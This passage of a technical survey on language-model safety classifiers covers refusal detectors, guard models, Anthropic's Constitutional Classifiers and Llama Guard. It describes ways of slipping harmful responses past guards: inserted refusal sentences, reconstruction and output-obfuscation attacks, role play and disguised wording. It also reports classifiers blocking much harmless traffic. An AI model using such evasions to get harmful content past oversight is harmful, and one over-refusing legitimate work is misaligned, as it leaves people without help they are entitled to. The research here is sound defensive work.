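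Other developers write the distinction between wording and content into a prompt. *Beyond Creed* (2026) uses general language models as judges and instructs them to ignore disclaimers if the reply still gives actionable help. Two such judges agreed fairly well on whether replies were refusals or compliance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71.

Two studies compared both string matching and a learned detector with human labels on the same replies. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, needed a refusal detector for a benchmark of toxin-design requests. They chose the SORRY-Bench benchmark's detector, a language model fine-tuned on human judgements of refusals.

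| Replies with human labels | String matching | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| 401 replies to XSTest prompts | 90.0% agreement, kappa 0.80 | WildGuard: 96.3%, kappa 0.93 |
| 200 replies in the study by Quan and colleagues | 77.5% agreement, kappa 0.54 | SORRY-Bench judge: 90.0%, kappa 0.80 |

The learned detector did clearly better in both studies. In the second, string matching found only 56.4% of the refusals, so it would have made the models look much more compliant than they were.

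The XSTest figures leave out 49 replies on which the three annotators disagreed. With these included, WildGuard's agreement with the majority label falls to 89.5%, which implies that it matched the majority on only about a third of the disputed replies. In the study's examples, WildGuard labeled a reply a refusal when the model asked for clarification, corrected a false premise, or mentioned a limitation before offering some help. These cases are hard for people too, but they show that a detector's score depends partly on what its users mean by refusal.

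Glass and Miron's results depend even more on the definition. They wanted to find every example in OpenOrca, a large instruction-tuning dataset, in which the response doesn't deliver what the user asked for. These include refusals, but many are responses to questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. They compared six published detectors with human labels on 450 examples and with their own machine labels on the rest of the dataset.

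| Detector | Type | Recall, human labels | Precision, machine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou's list | Phrases | 4.1% | 12.6% |
| XSTest list | Phrases | 5.4% | 7.1% |
| DistilRoBERTa-rejection | Classifier | 1.7% | 14.8% |
| Do-Not-Answer Longformer | Classifier | 0.4% | 26.0% |
| Minos-v1 | Classifier | 17.0% | 21.5% |
| WildGuard | Guard model | 94.1% | 19.5% |

Judging the phrase lists by their low recall is partly unfair, since their makers designed them only for refusals of harmful requests. Their low precision is harder to excuse. Of the replies that Zou's list flagged, 81% had been labelled compliant by all five machine passes. The list flagged them because phrases like "I cannot" are common in normal answers.

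Two of the learned classifiers had even lower recall than the phrase lists, so replacing a list with a trained model doesn't guarantee an improvement. WildGuard did much better, and Glass and Miron note that it judges whether the response answered the request. Its precision was low mostly because noncompliance was rare, with only 1.28% of the dataset unanimously labelled noncompliant. Its precision may also be underestimated, because the machine labels missed some noncompliance that people found.

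Judging harm is less settled than judging refusal. Even on HarmBench's own validation set, the HarmBench classifier agreed with people 82.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for an earlier classifier, GPTFuzzer, according to *HarmMetric Eval* (2025). *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) describes that set as 596 pairs of requests and replies, each labeled by three annotators.

Learned judges also disagree with each other. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared four classifiers on several benchmarks and found that most pairs had a kappa below 0.20. Some of the classifiers were built to detect different things. For example, a detector of rude language shouldn't flag polite instructions for a crime. But a study's attack success rate can still depend on which learned judge the researchers choose.

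### Refusal wording as a shortcut in guard models

A learned classifier that reads the whole reply could, in principle, catch an apology followed by instructions. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether guard models do this. They first audited two training datasets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train, the training set of the GuardReasoner models. The table shows how the datasets label responses to harmful prompts.

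| Response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labeled "unharmful". A classifier that called every refusal harmless and every other response harmful would match 89% of the labels in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. A classifier may therefore learn to rely on refusal wording instead of content, and WildGuardMix has no harmful refusals on which this shortcut would fail.

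To see whether guards had taken the shortcut, Feng and colleagues inserted refusal sentences into responses known to be harmful. They tried three refusal sentences, based on common refusals in WildGuardMix, and three control sentences that didn't refuse anything. A guard failed on a response if it correctly classified the original as harmful but classified it as unharmful after at least one of the three insertions. The results below are for sentences inserted at the start of 282 harmful responses from WildGuardTest, the test set that accompanies WildGuardMix.

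| Guard model | Training data | Recall before insertion | Failures, refusal sentences | Failures, control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
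| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Undisclosed | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Undisclosed | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The failure rates are percentages of all harmful responses, including those the guard missed from the start, so WildGuard's 37.7% is in addition to the 32.6% it already missed. An attacker who could try all three sentences would reduce its recall from 67% to about 30%, which means more than half of its correct detections are vulnerable. The control sentences had almost no effect, which rules out the explanation that adding any sentence would cause these failures.

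On the test set of Aegis 2.0, a safety dataset with deliberately varied harmless responses, WildGuard's failure rate reached 59.4% when the sentence came at the end of the response. The two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it stayed close to their control rates. When a guard family came in two sizes, the smaller guard usually failed more often.

The models had learned more than a list of phrases. When Feng and colleagues inserted fragments of refusal sentences, WildGuard's failure rate rose as the fragment became more complete, from 4.6% to 21.4% for one sentence and from 7.1% to 37.7% for another. A fragment that didn't express refusal had no effect. A string rule gives the same result whether it matches two words or a full sentence.

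An inserted sentence could also make a guard label a harmful response unharmful while still classifying it as complying with the request. When WildGuard's harmfulness label changed in this way, it also relabelled the response as a refusal in 62% of cases. Qwen3Guard-8B did so in only 19%.

### Repairing the guards without retraining

Feng and colleagues then looked for the parts of each guard that produced the shortcut. They collected up to 300 cases in which a refusal sentence had changed the verdict, along with 150 ordinary refusals and compliant responses that they wanted the guard to keep treating as before. They froze the guard's weights and trained a switch for each attention head and each neuron in its feed-forward layers. The training sorted these components into a group that reproduced the guard's normal verdicts and a smaller group that reproduced the mistaken ones. They permanently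 disabled the smaller group, which contained 0.7% to 8.6% of the components.

They applied this repair to the seven guards outside the Aegis 2.0 group. On WildGuardTest, the mean failure rate for refusal sentences at the start of a response fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. Before the repair, the control sentences had caused failures in about 4.2% of cases in the same guards. WildGuard's rate fell from 37.7% to 2.9%, but GuardReasoner-1B's fell only from 21.7% to 11.7%.

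The repair also worked for refusal sentences in the middle or at the end of a response, although the training cases had them only at the start. On BeaverTails, a dataset not used in training, mean failures fell from 17.0% to 4.0%. However, all these tests used the same three refusal sentences as the training, so they don't show how well the repair handles unfamiliar wording.

The side effects were small on average. On WildGuardTest, mean F1 for harmful responses fell from 75.3 to 75.0, while recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7%. Higher recall with nearly the same F1 suggests that precision fell, so the repaired guards probably flag more harmless responses. In the five guards that also label refusals, recall on genuine refusals dropped from 98.9% to 96.9%. The guards could still recognise refusals after losing most of their tendency to label a response safe because it contains one, which suggests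 that the ability and the tendency depend on partly different components.

### Whether the guards inherited the string rule

The shortcut resembles the old string rule in that an apology can hide harmful content, but Feng and colleagues trace it to how developers collect responses. Developers often get harmless responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and harmful responses from models without it. Refusal and harmlessness are then correlated in the data, even if nobody has written a phrase list. Labelling could strengthen the correlation if people or models tend to label a response harmless because it contains a refusal, though the audit doesn't test this.

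The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because Feng and colleagues didn't retrain any guard on different data. The guards they compared also differ in size, base model and training method. The two GuardReasoner models share a training set but have failure rates of 21.7% and 16.0%, so the data can't be the only factor. Qwen3Guard-8B stayed fairly close to its control rate, and its training data are undisclosed.

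It is also unclear why Aegis 2.0 would protect a guard. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which explain the harm or offer an alternative instead of simply refusing. A guard can learn from these that a response can be safe without a refusal, but not directly that a response containing a refusal can be harmful, which is the case missing from WildGuardMix. Perhaps the greater variety makes wording a less useful shortcut overall, so the guard relies more on content.

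Researchers could test this more cleanly by training the same guard twice, once on WildGuardMix as it is and once with added harmful responses that contain refusal wording and are labeled "harmful". If the second version resisted the inserted sentences, the imbalance would be the likely cause. To test whether a guard inherits errors from a string rule, researchers could train one guard on refusal labels from a phrase list and another on human labels for the same responses, then compare their errors on phrases outside the list.

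Some systems contain an explicit version of the shortcut, such as GLiGuard's hand-written rule that a refusal label overrides an unsafe one. Feng and colleagues didn't test GLiGuard, but in WildGuard, at least one of the three inserted sentences changed the refusal label from compliance to refusal on 51.5% of harmful responses. If GLiGuard's refusal label is similarly easy to change, its rule will pass such responses even when the model has correctly detected the harm.

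## Written specifications that generate the training data

A team that generates its training data can ask a language model to write unusual cases, such as the harmful responses with refusal wording that WildGuardMix lacks, whereas a team that collects its data has to find them. Somebody still has to think of each case before the model can be asked to write it.

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Anthropic generates training data for its classifiers from a constitution, a written specification that serves as the seed rule. The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are attack strategies that work on nearly every question in a field and could therefore help a novice through a long process such as making a chemical weapon. Each generated example takes its label from the category and instruction that produced it, so nobody has to label it by hand, but anything the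 constitution misses will also be missing from the training data.

### From categories to training examples

The researchers published a constitution for chemical weapons. Its harmful part covers acquiring, producing and delivering the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly, along with evading the checks on buyers. The harmless part is much longer and is divided into three groups.

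| Group | Examples | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Acquiring or producing restricted chemicals | Harmful |
| Harmless chemistry | The chemistry of cooking, cosmetics and fireworks | Harmless |
| Harmful requests outside chemistry | Counterfeiting money, phishing | Harmless |
| Harmless requests outside chemistry | Gardening advice, making a sandwich | Harmless |

"Harmless" here means only that a text isn't about chemical weapons. This classifier should let a request for a phishing email pass.

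Some of the harmless entries use the same words as the harmful ones. They include "purification of natural gas", "scaling up production of agriculture" and "developing release systems for a computer program". The researchers don't explain these entries, but they seem intended to keep a classifier from relying on keywords. A classifier that flagged every mention of scaling up production would wrongly flag the farming examples.

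A helpful-only model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, then writes prompts for every category, along with harmful and harmless responses to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. This should weaken the refusal shortcut, because the same model writes both kinds of response and refusal wording no longer marks the harmless ones. However, the training data has few examples of an apology followed by harmful instructions, and the researchers don't report testing that case.

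Next, the team varies the examples. It translates and paraphrases them, changes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the chatbot), rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combines these changes. Every copy keeps the original's label. Lang and colleagues found that a classifier can correct a wrong label if similar texts have correct ones. But copying a wrong label also mislabels the paraphrases that might have corrected it, so the original labels have to be good.

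The team also asked a model to invent new attacks for a prototype. They left these out of the later chemistry classifier because the supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the harmful categories and made the labels noisier. The researchers advise checking that generated attacks draw harmful answers from a helpful-only model, since poor examples can make the classifier worse. They say they haven't tested all of their practical advice in controlled experiments.

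Finally, they add ordinary harmless prompts and responses from contractors, then fine-tune one language model as an input classifier, which reads the user's prompt, and another as an output classifier, which reads only the chatbot's response. The input classifier receives the prompt in a template that describes the task and ends with "The dialog was", so it classifies the prompt by predicting the next word.

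The team also trains the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, whatever the message is about, because the output classifier can't classify a response it can't decode. This rule will block some harmless puzzles.

### Scoring a response as it appears

A chatbot shows its response while it is still writing, so the output classifier has to decide before the response is complete. The researchers add a small layer to the language model that produces a score after every token. Let $y$ be 1 if the whole response is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let $p_k$ be the predicted probability, after $k$ tokens, that the whole response is harmful. For a response of $T$ tokens, the training loss is

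$$\mathcal L=\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{next token}}+\sum_{k=1}^{T}\ell(y,p_k),$$

where $\ell$ is $-\log p_k$ for a harmful response and $-\log(1-p_k)$ for a harmless one. The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. It acts as a regulariser, discouraging the model from drifting too far from ordinary language modelling. The sum penalises the classifier at every token for disagreeing with the label of the full response.

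The probability $p_k$ could simply be the score $s_k$ at token $k$. But once a score crosses the threshold, the system stops the response for good, and a lower score later on makes no difference. The highest score so far therefore describes the system's behaviour better. Training on this maximum alone can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token affects the update, so the researchers blend the two:

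$$p_k=(1-\omega)\,s_k+\omega\max_{j\le k}s_j.$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and rises to 1 by three quarters of the way through training.

Suppose the scores after four tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and the system stops the response when a score reaches 0.8. The user never sees the fourth token. Using the maximum score so far changes the fourth probability from 0.4 to 0.9. If the response is harmful, the loss at that token falls from 0.92 to 0.11, because the system has already caught it. If the response is harmless, the loss rises from 0.51 to 2.30, because the false alarm has cut off the rest of the answer.

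To check whether the classifier stops responses early enough, the team also sampled 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts. The full system blocked 96.7% of them. A language model graded the truncated text and classified 117 of the 10,000 responses as already containing harmful information when the output classifier cut them off.

The label for the whole response causes a further problem at the start. Take two responses with the same innocent opening, one of which later turns harmful. The loss pushes the classifier towards a probability of 50% throughout that opening, although nothing in it is harmful yet. In the 2026 sequel, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers change the loss for a small classifier called a probe, which reads the chatbot's own internal activity. They average the probe's raw scores, or logits, over 16 tokens to smooth out brief spikes. They then weight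 the loss at each position by

$$w_k=\frac{e^{\bar z_k}}{\sum_j e^{\bar z_j}},$$

where $\bar z_k$ is the smoothed logit. If three positions have logits of −3, −3 and 2, the last receives 98.7% of the weight. The innocent opening of a harmful response then contributes almost nothing to the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless response contributes nearly everything. In an ablation, the weighting and the smoothing each lowered the success rate of attacks, and using both lowered it most.

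### What the harmless categories contribute

The strongest evidence that the constitution supplies a useful bias comes from an experiment in which the researchers left out the data from its harmless categories but kept the harmful examples and the contractors' harmless pool. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that including the harmless-category data improved robustness by over 40%, but doesn't specify whether that means percentage points.

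Harmless examples help a classifier catch more attacks because they allow a lower threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that false positives stay within a limit. For example, a classifier trained on plenty of harmless chemistry might meet the limit with a threshold of 0.3, which 90% of attacks exceed. A classifier trained without any might give questions about developing photographs a score of 0.7. Because it can't distinguish harmless chemistry from dangerous chemistry, it would need a threshold of 0.8 to meet the same limit, and its recall would be perhaps only 50%.

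The harmless categories may also help by keeping the classifier from relying on writing style, because they add harmless prompts from the same model that generates the harmful ones. Without them, all the harmless prompts would come from contractors, and a classifier could separate the two groups partly by style, which has no connection to weapons. The form of a sentence can also reveal its label in other synthetic datasets.

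The researchers also removed one harmless group at a time. Every removal reduced performance, especially for the output classifier, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers. Even the group with gardening advice and workout plans helped, which fits the explanation about writing style because those topics are far from the boundary of chemical weapons. But the same group contains the entries on purifying gas and scaling up agriculture, so it could also have helped by making the classifiers rely less on particular words. One could test between these explanations by replacing the categories with harmless prompts on arbitrary topics, generated by the same model, and measuring how much of the gain returns.

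More training data, more kinds of variation, and larger classifiers generally improved recall at a fixed limit on false positives. Larger input classifiers also had a smaller gap in performance between attacks built from familiar transformations and attacks built from unfamiliar ones. But the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* didn't improve when trained on more than about a quarter of the dataset.

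These results support the view that a classifier can start from a written rule and generalise beyond it. The constitution doesn't mention most of the wordings in the training set, and the classifier has to handle still more wordings in use. However, the researchers only compared using more of a constitution with using less of one. They didn't compare it with hand-labelled data of the same size, which would be hard to obtain for such a rare harm.

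### Tests against disguised requests

For the chemistry classifiers, the team built automated attacks based on ten questions about chemical weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the held-out attempts on its own and over 95% with the classifiers. The system also beat versions that used a larger language model as the classifier, prompted but not fine-tuned.

The held-out set has 5,681 attempts, built from transformations that the training data did not include. The result is therefore good evidence that the classifiers recognise familiar questions in unfamiliar forms, which a list of phrases would do badly. But the attempts express only ten questions, so the result is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar harms. The classifiers could score well and still miss many requests in a category of harm that the constitution leaves out. The team also used its jailbreak dataset to choose the thresholds,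 which may have slightly inflated the result.

Human testers can try strategies that an automated generator wouldn't produce. The prototype guarded against a broader range of weapons, and 183 active participants tried to make it answer ten questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). No submitted attack obtained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave, though some obtained several.

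According to Anthropic's announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 participants in a public demonstration in February 2025 spent about 3,700 hours attacking a system that guarded against chemical weapons questions. Four got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful strategies included role play and disguised wording. The success of disguised wording suggests that the classifiers still depended partly on how a harmful request was phrased, although the rule behind their training data was written in terms of meaning.

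### Harmless requests that the classifiers blocked

The prototype resisted red-teaming, but it also blocked about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. The researchers had favoured robustness when they chose its design and thresholds, so this figure doesn't show how precise a constitution can be. However, the red-teaming results do come from a system that was too restrictive to deploy.

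| Classifier | Text | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, several kinds of weapon | Claude.ai traffic | About 44% |
| Improved version, several kinds of weapon | Claude.ai traffic | About 1.74% |
| Chemistry version | Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Chemistry version | Public chats about chemistry | 3.4% on top of the model's own refusals |
| Chemistry version | General exam questions in chemistry (MMLU) | 1.50% |
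| Chemistry version | Graduate-level chemistry questions (GPQA) | 26.05% |

It is fairer to compare the prototype's 44% with the later system's 1.74% than with the often-cited 0.38-point increase. The two systems had different constitutions. After the prototype, the team expanded the harmless categories, recalibrated the thresholds, added more kinds of variation and switched to a smaller model. Because it made these changes together, the comparison doesn't show how much the constitution contributed. The 0.38-point increase amounts to about 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations and wasn't statistically significant.

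Averages over all traffic don't show where the errors fall, because most people never ask a chatbot about chemistry. Among 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from the public WildChat dataset, the classifiers blocked 3.4% beyond those the chatbot refused, about nine times the increase in general traffic. They blocked more than one in four of the graduate-level questions.

The researchers attribute the errors on graduate-level questions to limited capability. At a fixed recall of 20%, larger classifiers generally had fewer false positives on chemistry than smaller ones, but a deployed system needs far higher recall.

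The constitution may be another cause. Its harmless chemistry categories lean towards household products, food and school lessons, with a few entries on subjects such as nanomaterials and chromatography. A model that generates examples from this list will probably write few questions that resemble a doctoral exam, so dense technical chemistry may occur mostly in the harmful examples. The team's preliminary experiments partly support this explanation. When an earlier classifier blocked too many harmless requests of some kind, adding that kind to the harmless categories and retraining reduced false positives. Both explanations could be right, since a larger model may need fewer examples to generalise correctly.

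### Starting from a model with its own idea of harm

A classifier's inductive bias also depends on the model its training starts from. The team compared three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, keeping the data and training settings the same. One was a base model, trained only to predict text. Another had also been trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third had also been trained to be helpful, even when that required being harmful.

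The base model produced the best input and output classifiers. Safety training lowered performance, even though the classifiers were also learning a safety task. The researchers suggest that a safety-trained model has a notion of harm that conflicts with the constitution. For example, it may treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, whereas this constitution covers explosives only in connection with chemical weapons.

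This is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain the third model's result. That model was trained to help with anything, which should weaken an overly broad notion of harm, yet it also did worse than the base model. The researchers think a similar conflict is the cause, but any extensive training after pretraining may instead make a model less adaptable. Starting from models fine-tuned on something unrelated to safety, such as translation, would help distinguish the two explanations.

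Either way, the result refines the earlier finding that pretraining helps a classifier go beyond its rules. General knowledge of language helped, but later training on a similar task hindered the classifier. If a team fine-tunes an existing chatbot into a guard model, the model may retain unwritten rules from the chatbot's developers as well as learning the team's written ones.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

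Further testing showed that the original design was vulnerable to two kinds of attack. Reconstruction attacks spread harmful information across a prompt, and output obfuscation attacks make a response look harmless on its own. Both worked because the classifiers were separate and neither received the prompt and response together. A better constitution could not have fully fixed this, because a classifier can't learn a meaning that depends on text it never receives.

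The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the response along with the prompt. They still generated the training data from a constitution. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the probe's score with Haiku's.

Testers attacked four systems in turn. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

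| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Traffic refused | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production system had the lowest rate, about 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries over an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. No attack obtained answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. But the rate is imprecise because it is based on a single vulnerability. If the production system were only as robust as the last generation, testers would expect to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together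 had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is somewhat stronger evidence of progress. Changes to the bounty and to half of the questions also make the rates harder to compare.

Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results therefore don't set an upper limit on what attackers can do.

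The compute savings are much clearer. The production system uses about one fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The first-generation system added 23.7%.

Anthropic also describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. The 0.38% was a statistically uncertain increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 0.05% is the share of traffic that the system flagged during a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which it scored real traffic without acting on it. The drop is about a third when compared with the team's newer implementation of the previous generation, which refused 0.073%. The exchange classifier and the cascade refused less than the production system.

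On attacks by human testers, the probe's scores correlated less closely with the Haiku classifier's than two fine-tuned classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also worked better than using either alone. If all errors came from the constitution, classifiers trained on its data should make much the same ones. These results therefore suggest that some errors depend on the learner, and combining different learners can reduce those errors. Combining learners can't help with harmful text that every classifier misses because the training data contain nothing like it.

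### Broad categories in Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader classifiers. When one flags a request, the system sends it to a less capable model. Anthropic intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch because it judged Fable 5 capable of substantially helping someone develop a biological weapon. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch.

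The classifier may have learned its task correctly, even though this looks like a keyword filter's mistake. If the specification covers nearly all of biology, it includes questions about protein. Retraining on more examples of the same categories would only make the classifier apply them more consistently. The August rewrite of the constitution was meant to fix the problem by having the classifier allow questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Anthropic still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, which have both beneficial and harmful uses.

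The revision took several weeks and drew on comments from experts inside and outside the company. It shows how quickly a team can change what a classifier flags when a model generates the training data. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no recall figure. Readers therefore can't tell from the 85% drop in fallbacks alone whether the classifier only became more precise or also began to miss more of that research.

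Most users rarely noticed the classifiers, even at launch. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. As with chemistry, an average over all sessions shows little about people who work in the restricted fields.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic trains its classifiers to distinguish four categories: prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. It also sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" that should catch more harmful requests near the boundary. Some false positives are therefore a policy choice, though users can't tell them apart from errors the classifiers learned in training.

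Parts of this specification depend on facts that the text of a request may not contain. Authorised security testing and a real intrusion can involve the same steps and differ in who does them and with whose permission. Another category covers software flaws that other widely available models can't find, so the correct label for a request can change from harmful to harmless as those models improve. A classifier can't infer such facts from the request alone, however many generated examples it trains on, so Anthropic blocks the high-risk category until it has better ways to give access to people it trusts.

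Retraining can also fix a specific weakness but create new false positives. In June, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocked this one technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

By September, the cybersecurity classifiers had also become less intrusive. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session. Fable 5.1, released that month, still had extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

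### Meanings and typical examples

A constitution avoids the main weakness of a word list because a category such as "acquiring restricted chemicals" covers a request in any language, whether or not it names a chemical. The generating model can also phrase such requests in thousands of ways. The earlier recall formula still applies if $c$ is the share of harmful requests that resemble the generated examples, $R_1$ is recall on those requests and $R_0$ is recall on the rest. A constitution should make $c$ much larger than a word list would, and a pretrained classifier may also raise $R_0$. But some harmful requests can still be unlike the generated examples.

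Sometimes none of a specification's categories covers a harmful request. The published chemistry constitution defines most of its harmful categories by reference to a treaty's list of chemicals, so a request about a dangerous substance that isn't on the list falls outside most of them, even if it plainly describes a weapon. The input classifier might still catch the request, because the classifier's template describes the harm more broadly as information useful for causing widespread harm with chemical weapons.

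In other cases, a category covers the request but the generating model never writes a similar example. If someone asks a model for a thousand questions about obtaining a chemical, many may be versions of the same direct, well-written question. Real users make spelling mistakes, leave out context and mention their purpose halfway through a long conversation. Paraphrasing and translation vary the wording, but they don't add situations that the model left out.

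The evidence for this second gap is indirect. *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests that data closer to real traffic could improve its classifiers, and warns that relying only on synthetic tests can lead to overfitting. Chen and colleagues found that the best pretraining filter on synthetic documents was not the best on real ones. To test for the gap directly, researchers could ask chemists who haven't read the constitution to write harmful and harmless requests, then compare the classifier's errors on these with its errors on generated requests from the same categories.

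A constitution is easier to fix than a trained classifier, since anyone can read it and add a missing category. But the team first has to find out that the category is missing. Users complain when a classifier blocks too much, and the blocked requests show which harmless categories to add, but someone whose harmful request gets through has no reason to report it. Without regular adversarial testing, revisions will therefore tend to improve the constitution's harmless categories faster than its harmful ones.

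## Written policies that labellers and classifiers read

Teams also apply written policies to existing text. People or language models can read the policy and label a collection of prompts and responses, and a classifier then learns from those labels without receiving the policy. Alternatively, the classifier receives the policy along with each text it judges, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the classifier.

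A classifier that is given the policy may still inherit blind spots, because it learned from examples how to interpret the policy.

### Labels from people and a jury of models

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built Aegis 2.0, a dataset of 34,248 prompts and prompt-response pairs. Its taxonomy has 12 core categories, including violence, self-harm, harassment and profanity. If none fitted, annotators chose "Other" and could describe the harm in their own words. The team later sorted these descriptions into nine finer categories, such as malware, fraud, manipulation and unauthorised advice. This exposed gaps in the taxonomy, but only for harms that occurred in the collected text. Annotators could also mark unclear cases "Needs Caution", which a developer can treat as safe or unsafe.

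The finer categories helped slightly. Removing them lowered average F1 on four outside tests from 0.803 to 0.787, although F1 rose on the OpenAI moderation set.

Twelve annotators labelled the items, with at least three labels for each. They agreed about 74% of the time, so even a detailed policy left them considerable room for interpretation.

Annotators labelled whole dialogues, so a dialogue in which a chatbot refused a harmful request counted as unsafe even though the response was harmless. If most annotators called a dialogue safe, the team labelled both the prompt and the response safe. If most called it unsafe, the team labelled the prompt unsafe and had three language models vote on the response. Training the guard model on the dialogue's label instead of these votes lowered its F1 on responses from 0.753 to 0.511 on WildGuardTest and from 0.789 to 0.521 on XSTest.

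The jury's labels also depended on an interpretation outside the written taxonomy. NVIDIA chose the three models and their prompts by how well their verdicts correlated with WildGuard's, because WildGuard's licence prevented the company from using it directly. A systematic error in WildGuard could therefore enter Aegis 2.0 without appearing in the taxonomy, and could also inflate the guard's score on WildGuardTest. However, Feng and colleagues found that guards trained on Aegis 2.0 largely resisted the refusal sentences that fooled WildGuard, so not every weakness carried over.

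### Correcting keyword labels with a teacher model

Language models can also revise labels that came from cruder rules. For *Protect*, a guard system for text, images and audio, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) combined public datasets with private company data. They checked the labels by hand and found that many reflected keywords rather than context. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro reason about each item, explain its decision and propose a label of "Passed" or "Failed" for toxicity, sexism, privacy or prompt injection.

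| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 48,218 | 17,004 |
| Labels the teacher disagreed with | 20.9% | 20.3% |
| From "Failed" to "Passed" | 9,738 | 2,104 |
| From "Passed" to "Failed" | 341 | 1,353 |

About 97% of the changes to text labels removed an apparent false alarm, as one would expect if the old labels treated a keyword as proof of harm. Gemini may also be more lenient than the original labellers. The keywords may still have missed a lot of harmful text, since relabelling can't add text that the source datasets never collected. The researchers audited samples of Gemini's changes but don't report what share people agreed with.

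The team was more cautious with images and kept every original "Failed" label, so the 2,104 changes away from "Failed" appear to be proposals that it didn't adopt. Keeping these labels avoids losing real violations but also preserves false alarms.

The 48,218 texts include the test set, so Protect's scores on text partly measure its agreement with Gemini. This gives Protect an advantage over guards trained on other labels.

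### Llama Guard's category prompt

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) put the taxonomy into the classifier's input. Meta's guard model receives a numbered list of categories with descriptions, the conversation, the required output format, and an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot. It answers "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the numbers of any violated categories. The probability of the first word serves as the score. In the paper's example, a user's question about how to buy a tiger in America is safe, but the chatbot's suggestion to steal one from a zoo falls under criminal planning.

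The taxonomy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Their descriptions contain specific rules. For example, if someone expresses an intention to self-harm, a reply without links to health resources counts as unsafe, however supportive it is.

Meta's red team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, three quarters of which went into training. To make the model's verdict depend on the list of categories, the researchers randomly removed categories that an example didn't violate and kept its label. They also removed all the categories that an example did violate and changed its label to "safe". They shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't memorise them.

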